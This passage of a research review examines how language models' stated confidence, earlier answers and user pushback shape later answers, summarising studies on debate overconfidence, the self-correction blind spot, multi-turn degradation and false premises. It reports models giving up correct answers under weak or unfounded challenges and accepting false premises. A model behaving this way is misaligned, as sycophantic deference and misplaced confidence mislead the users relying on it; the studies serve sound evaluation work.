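Training seems to matter more than the chat format. In a separate test of answer probabilities, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that training a raw model to be a chatbot increased calibration error by 13.1 points on average, and the chat format added another 2.7.

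### How much contrary advice should count

The 85% switching rate points to an error in the opposite direction. Suppose that a model is 80% confident in B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says A. If B is correct, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If A is correct, the adviser is right, which happens 70% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the updated confidence in B:

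P(B | adviser says A) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

When an adviser disagrees with a model's answer to a two-option question, the model should become less sure, but it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Kumaran and colleagues measured the point at which Gemma 3 12B actually switched when its first answer was hidden.

| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence below which an ideal reasoner switches | Confidence below which Gemma mostly switched |
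|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

At 80% confidence, then, the model would usually have given up B to follow an adviser less reliable than itself. The top row is even stranger, because an adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question is no better than chance, so its opinion should have no effect.

Confidence falls more after disagreement than it rises after agreement, but that alone does not prove a bias, because the ideal changes can also be unequal. In the worked example, agreement should raise confidence from 80% to 90%, while disagreement should lower it from 80% to 63%. Comparing each change with its own ideal gives better evidence. With the first answer hidden, the model's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after contrary advice and only 1.10 times as far after supporting advice. In the example, a ratio of 2.58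 would lower confidence in B from 80% to about 37%, though this is a rough illustration because the ratio is an average over advisers of different accuracies.

When the model could see its first answer, it still overreacted to disagreement. After the researchers subtracted the confidence boost from seeing that answer, the reaction was about twice as large as it should have been. The boost outweighed the overreaction, so average confidence ended 8.6 points too high. In ordinary chat the earlier answer is always visible, so both errors occur together, and a model can seem stubborn in one exchange and easily swayed in another.

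Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential. They doubt that sycophancy is the whole explanation, because a sycophantic model should also overreact to agreement. The adviser was another model and gave advice only once, so the result does not show how models respond to users who keep objecting over many turns.

GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see those answers. The researchers could not measure o1-preview's confidence because they could not obtain its probabilities. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice well enough to test.

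### Two debaters who both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, ran 60 three-round policy debates among ten then-leading models. After each round, both models in a debate privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100.

Only one side of a debate can win, so the two sides' chances of winning can add up to at most 100%. If both sides claim 75%, at least one claim is too high. In a single debate, that might be an understandable misjudgement by one side. But if debaters claim 75% on average and exactly half of them win, they are overconfident by 25 points on average. This is true whoever wins each debate, so the calculation doesn't depend on AI judges, which proved unreliable in the study.

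In 37 of the 60 debates (61.7%), both sides claimed at least a 75% chance of winning. When a model debated a copy of itself, average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. The copies were equally good debaters, and even if one side of the motion was easier to defend, the average over both sides should have been 50%.

Telling the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50% corrected their initial confidence to 50.0%, but it still rose to 57.1%. Prompting them to consider how they might lose cut the rise to about three percentage points.

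The rise in confidence fits the idea that a model becomes surer as its own arguments accumulate in the context, but the study did not isolate that cause. A model might rate any debater more highly after reading three rounds of fluent argument. To test this, researchers could give the transcript to a fresh copy of the model with no assigned side and ask it to estimate each debater's chance of winning. If the two estimates added up to about 100%, the extra confidence would come from having taken part in the debate. Some of it may also be role-play, since a debater is supposed to sound sure of winning. However, the models gave their ratings privately, so they had no opponent to bluff.

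### What the stated number measures

If stated confidence rises with commitment, it may reflect how likely a model is to stick with an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this on eight models. Each model answered a question, stated its confidence, and later chose whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The model was not told about this choice until after it had stated its confidence.

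Kumaran measured how well stated confidence predicted whether an answer was right and whether the model later kept it. The AUC was higher for whether the model kept the answer, by 0.16 on average. For example, if stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 60% of the time, it would typically be higher for an answer the model kept than for one it withdrew about 76% of the time. Answer probabilities showed no such difference.

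Even without motivated reasoning, a model's stated confidence could predict whether it keeps an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The model might form an honest but noisy estimate of whether it is right and base its decision on that estimate, withdrawing every answer that falls below some cutoff. To rule this out, Kumaran took four models that answered without reasoning first and removed the part of their stated confidence that their answer probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would keep its answer, with a median AUC of 0.64, but it was no better than chance at predicting whether the answer was right (0.49).

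This argument relies on answer probabilities being a good measure of the model's evidence, as they were in those four models. In the reasoning models, where the uncertainty is spread through a long chain of thought, stated confidence predicted correctness better than answer probabilities did in four of the seven comparisons. A reasoning model's stated confidence is therefore worth considering, even though it predicted the model's later decision better than it predicted the truth.

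Kumaran also trained probes on the activations of Gemma 4 31B from just after it had answered, before anyone asked about the answer. The probes predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer with an AUC of about 0.94, but whether the answer was correct with an AUC of only 0.66.

### Confidence over repeated turns

Each time a user asks a model to explain itself further, the context gains more of the model's own text but no new evidence. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, predicted that stated confidence would rise under these conditions. Three models answered a question and then received four neutral follow-ups, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" The table gives the change in stated confidence from the first turn to the fifth, in percentage points.

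| Model | Factual questions | Technical questions | Open-ended questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −9.4 | −3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +2.6 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.1 |

The predicted rise in stated confidence did not appear. Claude became less confident, and the changes in GPT-5.2 and Gemini were too small to distinguish from chance. On factual and technical questions, the models' confidence began at about 98% to 100%, so it had little room to rise.

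Each model answered only 15 questions, five of each kind, and the overall fall in Claude's stated confidence depends almost entirely on the five open-ended ones. The result has a p-value of 0.029, which is weak evidence given that the study tested three models. It is also unclear how Harshavardhan obtained a confidence figure for both the first and last turns, since the follow-up meant to elicit it appeared only once per question.

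Harshavardhan puts more weight on calibration error, which for GPT-5.2 rose from 35.5 points at the first turn to 62.9 at the fifth, but was 19.6, 48.4 and 5.9 in between. The model's stated confidence barely moved, so these swings must come largely from changes in its accuracy scores, and most of the error came from open-ended questions with no single correct answer. In the control condition, where Gemini answered the same questions in five separate sessions, its calibration error fell from 32.7 points to 0.5 by the second session. Harshavardhan describes this as a natural improvement that conversation suppresses, but it is more likely an artefact of the scoring, because separate sessions share no memory and the model had no way to improve from one to the next.

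A small test reported in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found a different pattern in answer probabilities. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B answered 200 visual mathematics questions, then repeatedly reasoned and answered again with its earlier attempts in the context. After one repetition, the probability of its answer was close to 100%, but its accuracy had not improved. The two results are compatible because an answer already in the context is easy to predict, so a model can be almost certain to repeat it while stating less confidence in it.

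Other work suggests caution about confidence figures from long conversations. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* that widely used methods of estimating confidence were poorly calibrated across turns. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports that misleading user feedback can make calibration worse.

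### What a confident tone tells the reader

These experiments measured models' probabilities and stated numbers, not tone, so any conclusion about tone is an inference from them. By Bayes' rule, a confident tone is evidence that an answer is right only to the extent that right answers sound more confident than wrong ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model is right 70% of the time, and that after taking a side it sounds confident in 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A confident answer is then about 71% likely to be right, so the reader learns almost nothing from the confident tone. Hesitation is a more useful signal, because a hesitant answer is only about 54% likely to be right. Researchers quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* similarly suggest asking a chatbot how confident it is, because an admission of low confidence is a good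 reason to distrust the answer, even though high confidence is not a good reason to trust it.

After a model has taken a side, a confident tone is better evidence that it will stand by its answer than that the answer is correct. Chakrabarti found that automatic detectors that rely on a model's uncertainty can fail for a similar reason on false claims that follow earlier false claims. It is better to ask for a numerical confidence estimate before assigning the model a side. Once the model has a side, the results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest pasting its answer into a new session as the user's own text and asking how likely it is to be right. In their tests this reduced overconfidence, but the models remained too confident on average.

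## How a model's earlier answers influence its later ones

A model becomes more confident in an answer when it can see that it already gave that answer, as the experiment with shown and hidden answers found. An earlier answer can also change how the model answers a different question. For example, after saying that chess is a sport, a model may become more or less likely to call chess dangerous.

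### Why an earlier answer works as evidence

Language models learn from text in which one statement by a speaker helps to predict the next. Suppose half of all adults call chess a sport. Of those who do, 40% also call it physically demanding, compared with 10% of those who don't. Someone predicting whether a stranger calls chess physically demanding would start at a 25% chance, and should raise that to 40% if the stranger calls it a sport or lower it to 10% if the stranger denies it.

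If a stranger is asked whether chess is a sport, their first answer is evidence of what they think, which helps a model predict their second. When a model answers for itself, both answers come from the same network, so the first usually contains no information about chess that the model lacked. A result that took a long calculation is an exception, because reading it saves the model from repeating the work. But the model still generates its second answer by predicting how the text continues, and the text now includes a speaker calling chess a sport. A first answer that was nearly random can therefore affect the second as much as a considered one.

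### Changing one word

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, preprint, November 2026) measured this effect in 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Nineteen had chatbot training, and the other three were base models without it. The test used six yes/no questions about each of 120 subjects (30 activities, 30 foods, 30 animals and 30 groups of people, such as politicians and nurses). For chess, the questions were whether it is a sport, a game, physically demanding, an art form, mainly a hobby, and dangerous. Pairing each question with every other question about the same subject, in both orders, gives 30 pairs per subject and 3,600 in all.

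Each conversation had a question, a one-word answer that Armstrong inserted as the model's own, and a second question about the same subject. Armstrong ran each conversation twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No", and changed nothing else, so any difference in the model's next answer must come from that word.

The measure uses log-odds, which are zero when "Yes" and "No" are equally likely and positive when "Yes" is more likely:

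ℓ = log P("Yes") − log P("No").

The coupling κ of a pair is the difference that the inserted answer makes to the log-odds of the second answer:

κ = ℓ(after "Yes") − ℓ(after "No").

If a model would otherwise be equally likely to answer "Yes" or "No" to the second question, an earlier "Yes" that raises the log-odds of "Yes" by one unit raises its probability to 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. An earlier "No" that lowers the log-odds by one unit reduces the probability to 27%. The coupling is the difference between the two shifts, 1 − (−1) = 2. The same coupling changes the probabilities less when the model is already confident. If the probability of "Yes" starts at 95%, the two results are 98% and 87%, so "Yes" remains more likely either way.

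In about two thirds of Armstrong's test pairs, the chat-trained models gave the second answer a probability of at least 99% when asked the second question on its own. Even so, swapping the first answer changed the probability of "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 18 of the 19 chat-trained models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the average change was 71 points.

Unexpectedly, in 15 of the 19 chat-trained models, an earlier "Yes" raised the chance of another "Yes" (a positive coupling) in fewer than half of the pairs. The meaning of the questions can explain at most part of this pattern. A person who calls chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby, but every model answered the same questions, and the share of positive couplings ranged from 12% to 100%. One version of Qwen3 4B had positive couplings in 12% of pairs when told to answer as a member of the public,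 and in 81% when told to answer as a helpful assistant.

### A shared internal direction

To see how the inserted word has this effect, Armstrong compared the model's activations at that word in the two versions of each conversation. For a question q, the difference is

d_q = h("Yes") − h("No"),

where h is the list of numbers that represents the word at a given layer. Armstrong calls d_q the commitment direction of the question. The more closely the directions of two questions matched, the more positive their coupling tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.85 depending on the model. Similar wording did not explain this, since correlations of 0.27 to 0.68 remained after Armstrong controlled for it and for the model's state before answering.

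The directions for different questions also had a large part in common, even across topics as different as food and politicians. Averaging them gives a single shared direction g, which Armstrong scaled to length one. Armstrong then removed it from the activations h at every word, across a range of layers:

h ← h − (h·g − m)g.

Here h·g is the activation's component along g, and m is the average of h·g in ordinary text, so the edit holds that component at a neutral level. After the edit, at most 17% of the coupling remained in every model. When Armstrong instead removed a random direction from the chat-trained models, between 75% and 106% remained.

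The edit also damaged some models' other abilities. Gemma 2 27B's perplexity (a standard measure of prediction error) on ordinary text rose to 15 times its normal value. Leaving the first token of the text unedited prevented most of this damage. Gemma 2 27B's perplexity then rose by only 10%, and that of the other 18 chat-trained models by at most 1.3%. But two of the Qwen3 models still changed a third or more of their answers to questions asked with no earlier answer in the context.

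Armstrong concludes that, in those two models at least, the shared direction does more than carry an earlier answer forward and is part of a general tendency to say yes or no. "Commitment" may also be too strong a word, because the inserted answers were always a bare "Yes" or "No", or "True" or "False" in one check. The shared direction might represent only whether the last answer was affirmative, and not any stance on chess or politicians.

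A model's training affects how it uses this record. Armstrong pushed the activations a fixed distance toward "Yes" along g and measured the change in the second answer. In the three base models, the push made "Yes" less likely for 0%, 0% and 21% of the questions. The shares were 14%, 49% and 43% in their chat-trained counterparts, and 96% in the Qwen3 4B version that was so sensitive to its instructions. Chat training therefore seems to change how a model responds to its earlier answers, and not always by making it agree with them more.

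### When consistency is correct

A model may be right to let an earlier answer affect a later one. For example, a tomato is a vegetable in cooking but not in botany. If the model has just called a tomato a fruit, it is probably using the botanical sense, so it would be consistent to then say that a tomato is not a vegetable. Answering each question from scratch could mix the two senses. Armstrong notes that removing the influence of earlier answers may be undesirable in tasks that need consistency across turns.

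Consistency becomes a fault when the second question has a definite answer that doesn't depend on the first. For example, 13 either divides 9677 or it doesn't, so if the model's answer depends on whether "Yes" or "No" was inserted, one of its two answers must be wrong. Many of Armstrong's questions are matters of judgement, such as whether a hamster is cute or whether most lawyers are overpaid, and a change in those answers is not an error in the same sense.

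Asking each pair of questions in both orders tests whether couplings like these could come from a coherent set of opinions. For any fixed population of speakers, the coupling is the same in either order. In the invented example about chess, calling it a sport changes the log-odds of "physically demanding" from log(0.1/0.9) to log(0.4/0.6), a coupling of about 1.79. In the other order, 80% of the people who call chess physically demanding also call it a sport, compared with 40% of the rest, and log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.4/0.6) is again about 1.79. A model whose couplings differed greatly between the two orders could not be drawing on one stable picture of what speakers believe. Armstrong asked every pair in both orders, so the data would allow this check.

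The consistency defence is stronger because the survey instructions were to answer as a randomly selected adult. When a model simulates an unknown person, its first answer is legitimate evidence about who that person is. Six models also answered as a helpful assistant, and the defence is weaker for those answers.

Armstrong also inserted the first answers instead of letting the models choose them, so the models would not have given many of these answers. An answer that a model reaches itself might have a different effect. The Qwen3 models can reason before answering, but Armstrong switched this off. Because the inserted answer always appeared as the model's own, the experiment does not show whether a user's "Yes" would have had the same influence.

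### The same error from the user and from the model

In 2025 experiments on the self-correction blind spot, Tsui found that models recovered much less often from an error in their own reply than from the same error in the user's message.

The errors came from three sets of problems: 286 trivial tasks with a wrong answer, 1,313 school mathematics problems with a planted mistake in the working, and 448 problems with mistakes that language models had actually made. The blind spot averaged 64.5% on these problems and 62.8% on separate tests of logic and object tracking, so it also occurs outside mathematics.

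Like Armstrong, Tsui looked for an internal direction, by subtracting the activations for an error in the user's message from those for the same error in the model's reply. The experiment used one Llama and one Qwen model with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Pushing the activations toward the "user" side, only at the last word of the error, generally made the models correct their own mistakes more often. A direction calculated from the school mathematics problems also worked on the other two sets, so it does not depend on one kind of error. Too strong a push could reduce accuracy, as on the trivial tasks, where Llama's fell from 48.6% to 27.3% at the highest setting.

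Adding "Wait" after an error removed most of the blind spot but hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it appears to work in another way. Tsui suggests that the word draws on an association from the training text, in which writers who say "wait" often go on to reconsider. Tsui also further trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that contained mistakes and their corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. The model improved on mathematics even though over 98% of the examples came from collections on other subjects, which suggests that it had learned to reconsider and not just learned more facts.

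Models that reason before answering had a small blind spot or none. Qwen3 32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own text with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on. Armstrong tested the same model with reasoning off, so the couplings might also be smaller in ordinary use. Tsui's results alone can't show this, because recovering from a mistake is a different task from answering a new question.

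A follow-up question in a conversation also differs from both of Tsui's conditions. The earlier answer is still marked as the model's own, but the model is starting a new reply, as it does when the error is in the user's message. A follow-up question should therefore remove much of the blind spot if it comes mostly from being in the middle of a reply, but the blind spot should persist if it comes from the error being in the model's own text.

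### A mathematical account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, a theoretical follow-up from July, propose a reason why models leave their own errors alone. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the activations and ask whether it grows or fades as the model writes. If J_t describes how a small change at one step affects the next, the effect over T steps is the product

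F = J₁ × J₂ × … × J_T.

The spectral radius ρ of F is the size of its largest eigenvalue. Roughly, it tells how much the most persistent kind of disturbance would grow or shrink if the same sequence of steps repeated. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that the blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, so that some errors never fade. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" restores correction exactly when its relative effect on the activations, κ (a different quantity from Armstrong's coupling), exceeds

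κ* = (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

These two claims are inconsistent. If ρ is 1.2, there should be a blind spot, but the threshold is −0.09. Since κ cannot be negative, any word would pass, and "the" should work as well as "Wait". If ρ is 0.5, the threshold is a high 0.33, but under the first claim there is no blind spot to correct. The published proof also derives the opposite condition, that κ must be below the threshold, and then reverses it with a brief verbal argument.

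The explanation of why a user's errors are different is weak too. Petrova and Vejsiu treat the model's error as a disturbance in the activations and the user's error as a fixed piece of text. But a transformer processes both as tokens in the same context, and a token the model has already written is as fixed as one the user wrote. They report that their predictions match measured blind spots to within 3.2%, but a close fit would not make the derivation valid. The useful part of the work is the idea of measuring how long an error's effect lasts inside a model and comparing this with how often the model corrects the error.

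### Essays for and against Putin

A whole essay gives a model much more of its own text to follow than a single "Yes". In October 2024, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 essays in favour of the Russian president Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution in statistics (*Kernels of Selfhood*, 2025). They then asked it to rate Putin's leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision on seven-point scales. They described the ratings as an unrelated task and told the model to rely on its broad knowledge rather than the essay.

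The ratings still shifted in the direction the essay had argued. The researchers combined them into one score, measured in standard deviations from the overall average. The score was 1.04 after a favourable essay, 0.00 after the essay on statistics and −1.03 after a critical one.

The method adapts Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, in which they got people to praise a boring task. In such experiments, people usually change their attitudes more, or only change them, if they believe they chose to say what they did. Lehr and colleagues tested for this in a larger study of 900 conversations. In half, they ordered the model to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but added that they already had plenty of one kind and that the other would be more useful.

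| Essay | Score when ordered to write it | Score when nominally free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Unrelated topic | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

When the model was told which essay to write, it rated Putin 1.76 points higher after a favourable essay than after a critical one. When it was nominally free to choose, the gap was 2.32 points. Compared with the unrelated essays, the choice wording added 0.29 to the shift in Putin's favour and 0.27 to the shift against him. About three quarters of the 2.32-point gap was therefore present without any choice, which, as Lehr and colleagues acknowledge, is unlike the usual result in people.

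The researchers also checked whether the model had simply written better essays when it was free to choose. Claude 3.5 rated all 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how positive they were, and controlling for these ratings hardly changed the result.

Lehr and colleagues call the effects enormous by the standards of research on people, but the comparison is misleading. Their measure of effect size divides the difference between two groups by the spread within each group. Repeated runs of one model probably vary less than the opinions of different people, so the same change in rating would produce a larger effect size for the model.

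### Human-like consistency or text in the context

Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o shows an analogue of the human drive for consistency and a "functional analog" of a sense of self. They do not claim it is conscious, and think it most likely mimics a pattern in human writing. They accept that a favourable essay in the context might by itself make later text more favourable, but argue that this would not make the model sensitive to choice.

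That argument leaves out the instruction to choose, which is also in the context. An essay written under orders is weak evidence of the writer's opinion, because admirers and critics of Putin would both have to write it. A volunteered essay is stronger evidence. Suppose that 80% of admirers and 20% of critics would agree to write in his favour. If a reader begins with even odds, a volunteered essay raises the chance that the writer is an admirer to 80%, while an ordered one leaves it at 50%. A model that predicts what this writer would say next should therefore rate Putin higher after a free choice than after an order, even if the model has no sense of self. This account doesn't explain the large shift after an order, which more likely comes from the essay's tone and content.

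Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, argue more generally that everything a model writes depends on its context, and that small changes in a prompt can alter the output in unexpected ways. A response to the word "choose" is therefore not a sign of selfhood, they argue. They repeated the original study three times, sometimes letting the model write the essay and sometimes supplying one in the user's message. The ratings moved toward the essay's position in every version, whether or not the model had written it.

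This is good evidence that an essay can influence a model that didn't write it. Cummins and colleagues go further and deny that the model meaningfully distinguishes its own text from the user's. Tsui's results count against that as a general claim, because the models treated the same sentence differently depending on whose turn it appeared in. The latitude experiment also counts against it, because a visible answer stopped influencing the model once the researchers attributed it to another model. An essay may influence the ratings through its content, whoever wrote it, while a short answer with no argument has more effect when the model takes it as its own.

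The repeats followed the first study, in which the model was always nominally free to choose, so they did not test whether a free choice shifts the ratings more than an order does. The argument about selfhood depends on that comparison. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) deny treating the model as human and say that new data contradict the criticism. A brief search found no independent repeat of the choice experiment. A useful repeat would vary the wording of both instructions and include essays supplied by the user. If the choice wording still enlarged the shift when the user had supplied the essay, the wording would be responsible, rather than the model's response to its own choice.

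## Factual reliability in single answers and in conversations

GPT-4 claimed that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, giving a wrong answer and a false justification in the same reply. A user who read only that reply had no later statement to compare it with. In a longer conversation, the user could ask for 13 × 745, and a correct reply would contradict the earlier claim. But if the user instead asked the model to simplify a fraction that contains 9677, it might divide by 13 and carry the mistake into a result where it is much harder to see. Experiments have found that later turns can expose an error or spread it.

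### Instructions split over several turns

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse models do when the user supplies information gradually. They split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one instruction, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must calculate how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds one detail per turn. Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably answer three hours, and must then withdraw that answer.

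They ran each instruction ten times on 15 models in three formats: the original instruction, the pieces as a bulleted list in a single message, and the pieces one turn at a time, with GPT-4o mini playing the user. The model could try several times in a split conversation, which ended when it gave a right answer. The table gives the average scores out of 100 for two of the strongest models.

| Task | GPT-4.1: original | GPT-4.1: split | Gemini 2.5 Pro: original | Gemini 2.5 Pro: split |
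|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 72.6 | 97.4 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 46.0 | 97.3 | 43.8 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 62.9 | 97.8 | 36.3 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 70.7 | 90.2 | 64.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 28.6 | 54.8 | 46.2 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, splitting the instruction lowered scores by an average of 39% relative to their original value. (The study's introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a relative drop of only 28%, but the results for the individual models do average 39%.) With the bulleted list, models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

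All 15 models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the loss may be different in current models. The two that reason before answering, o3 and DeepSeek R1, lost about as much as the rest.

### Lower ability and lower consistency

A model that scores 60% on average may always fail the same four problems out of ten, or it may solve every problem on some attempts and not on others. To separate these cases, Laban and Hayashi used the scores from the ten runs of each instruction, taking the 90th percentile as the model's ability and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles as its inconsistency. Splitting the instructions lowered ability by 16% and raised inconsistency by 112%. In the split format, the gap between a good run and a bad run of the same instruction averaged 50 points.

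This separation is cruder than it sounds, because four of the six tasks are scored as pass or fail. A model that solves a problem in six runs out of ten scores 100 at the 90th percentile and 0 at the 10th. If it had previously solved that problem every time, the whole decline would count as lost consistency rather than lost ability. The result does show that the models could usually still reach the right answer in some runs.

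Setting the temperature to zero, which reduces randomness in word choice, lowered the gap for GPT-4o to 2.8 points with the original instructions but left it at around 30 or more with the split ones. Laban and Hayashi suggest that a difference of one token in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

### Answering too early

In the programming and mathematics tasks, scores averaged 30.9 when the model first tried a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation. The average rose steadily with later first tries, reaching 64.4 when the model waited until the last fifth.

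Laban and Hayashi think that a model that answers early guesses at the missing details and then fails to discard those guesses. The timing alone does not prove this, because the models chose when to answer, and the problems they answered early may have differed in kind from those they answered late. But the length of the answers fits their explanation. Even among fully correct programs, those from split conversations were 27% longer than those from the original instructions, as one would expect if the model had been patching an earlier attempt.

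The best evidence comes from a variation in which the user restated every piece of the task in a final message. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it was given only that list, but 76.6 when the list came at the end of a split conversation. The user's earlier messages added no information and contained nothing false, so the model's own attempts most likely caused the difference, although the extra length may have contributed.

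Long conversations don't always lower accuracy. When the researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translate a document two sentences at a time, the models did about as well as when they got the whole document at once, because a new sentence seldom changes the translation of an earlier one. Many factual conversations are similar. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and then for the capital of Chile, the model has nothing to revise. The risk is greater when a later answer depends on an earlier one, as when a choice of treatment follows a diagnosis.

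### False premises that someone else supplied

The benchmark *PHRBENCH* (2026) tests what happens after a false statement enters the context. It uses 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Each question has one version with a true statement added and several with a false one, for a total of 4,820 test items. Some false statements contradicted a rule of the subject, some misstated a condition of the problem, and others relied on an outdated theory.

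The 18 models were right 7.7 percentage points less often with a false statement added to the question than with a true one. The true statements may have helped, so this gap may overstate the loss relative to the question alone. Misreported conditions lowered accuracy the most, and outdated theories barely lowered it.

The researchers also sorted the responses by how the model treated the false statement, whatever its final answer. A model could accept the statement, correct it, or avoid it by answering without using or disputing it.

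| Model | Right with true addition | Right with false addition | Accepted | Avoided | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6% | 44.7% | 41.1% | 55.2% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 46.4% | 45.6% | 42.6% | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.5% | 48.4% | 47.2% | 33.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 58.2% | 47.4% | 33.2% | 27.7% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.0% | 43.8% | 47.1% | 27.3% | 25.6% |

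Averaged over all 18 models, 40% of responses accepted the false statement, 45% avoided it and 15% corrected it. Responses that corrected the statement did not always answer the question correctly. Qwen3 235B corrected the statement in 39.1% of its responses, but it did so and also answered correctly in only 24.9% of them all.

GPT-5.2 lost the most accuracy and corrected very few errors, but its responses averaged only 45 tokens, which leaves little room for a visible correction. In some responses counted as avoidance, the model may therefore have detected the error without mentioning it.

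The researchers conclude that stronger models are more vulnerable to false context. In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy fell by 4 points in the smallest model and 8 in the largest, but the smallest started with much lower accuracy, so both lost a similar share of their correct answers, about 15% or 16%. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, the larger models did lose a bigger share.

The researchers wrote these false premises, so *PHRBENCH* tests how models treat false information from elsewhere, such as a faulty web page or another model's output, rather than their own mistakes. Tsui's results on the blind spot suggest that a model's own false premise could do more harm.

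### Giving up a correct answer

In a conversation, a model can also replace a right answer with a wrong one because the user objects. Ideally, it would defend the answers it has good grounds for and reconsider the others.

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether models defend the answers they are more confident in. They asked seven models questions about obscure facts, graduate-level science, school mathematics and the output of short programs. After each answer, they challenged the model without giving evidence, for instance by writing that the answer was incorrect, and recorded whether the model kept its answer.

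They measured the model's confidence separately, in most cases from the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true. Then they sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the share the model kept in each group. Their score is the rank correlation between confidence and the share kept. It is 1 if the model always keeps a larger share of the more confident answers, and −1 if it always keeps a smaller share. The table gives averages over the four sets for the commercial models.

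| Model | Consistency score | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | 66.5% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 60.7% | 27.2% |

A model that defends its confident answers does not necessarily defend its correct ones. GPT-4o mini has the best consistency score, but it kept wrong answers almost as often as right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the worst score and the widest gap between how often it kept right answers and how often it kept wrong ones. Part of that gap arises because it gave up all of its roughly 19 wrong answers in mathematics. Without the mathematics questions, GPT-4o's gap is slightly wider than Gemini 2.5 Pro's (19 points against 18).

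The score also depends on how researchers measure confidence. On the obscure facts, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when they used its probabilities, so it tended to abandon the answers to which it had assigned the highest probability. It scored 0.64 when they asked each question 100 times and counted how often the same answer came back.

Pal and colleagues tried five challenges on the three open-weight models. Stronger wording did not always make the models change their answers more often, but Mistral Small kept 73% of its right answers after "Are you sure your answer to the initial question is correct?" and 43% after a statement that the answer was incorrect. Changing some answers after such a statement is reasonable, since the user may know something relevant. But the experiments on confidence found that models tend to give contrary advice too much weight.

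Two studies from early 2026 disagree about how useful a model's confidence is. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models that eventually gave way to persuasion began with an average confidence of 4.2 out of 5, which fell each round until they changed their answers. Models with lower initial confidence were more likely to give way. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), however, the confidence of reasoning models barely predicted whether their answers were correct (AUC 0.57). A drop in confidence may therefore help predict that a model will change its answer, but not whether it should.

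### One-sided arguments

A user who gives reasons for disagreeing adds more to the model's context than one who only objects. The main studies of this use matters of opinion, where a change of stance is not a factual error, but they show how much the arguments in the context can determine what a model says.

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) gave nine models human-written arguments on up to 107 public controversies. When Llama 3.1 405B saw only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, it opposed the law in every run. With one favourable argument added, it opposed the law in 6.7% of runs. Changes were usually smaller. On the study's scale, a model that started entirely on one side and switched completely whenever most arguments favoured the other would score 33 out of 100. The five models that faced all 107 issues scored between 5.2 and 7.1.

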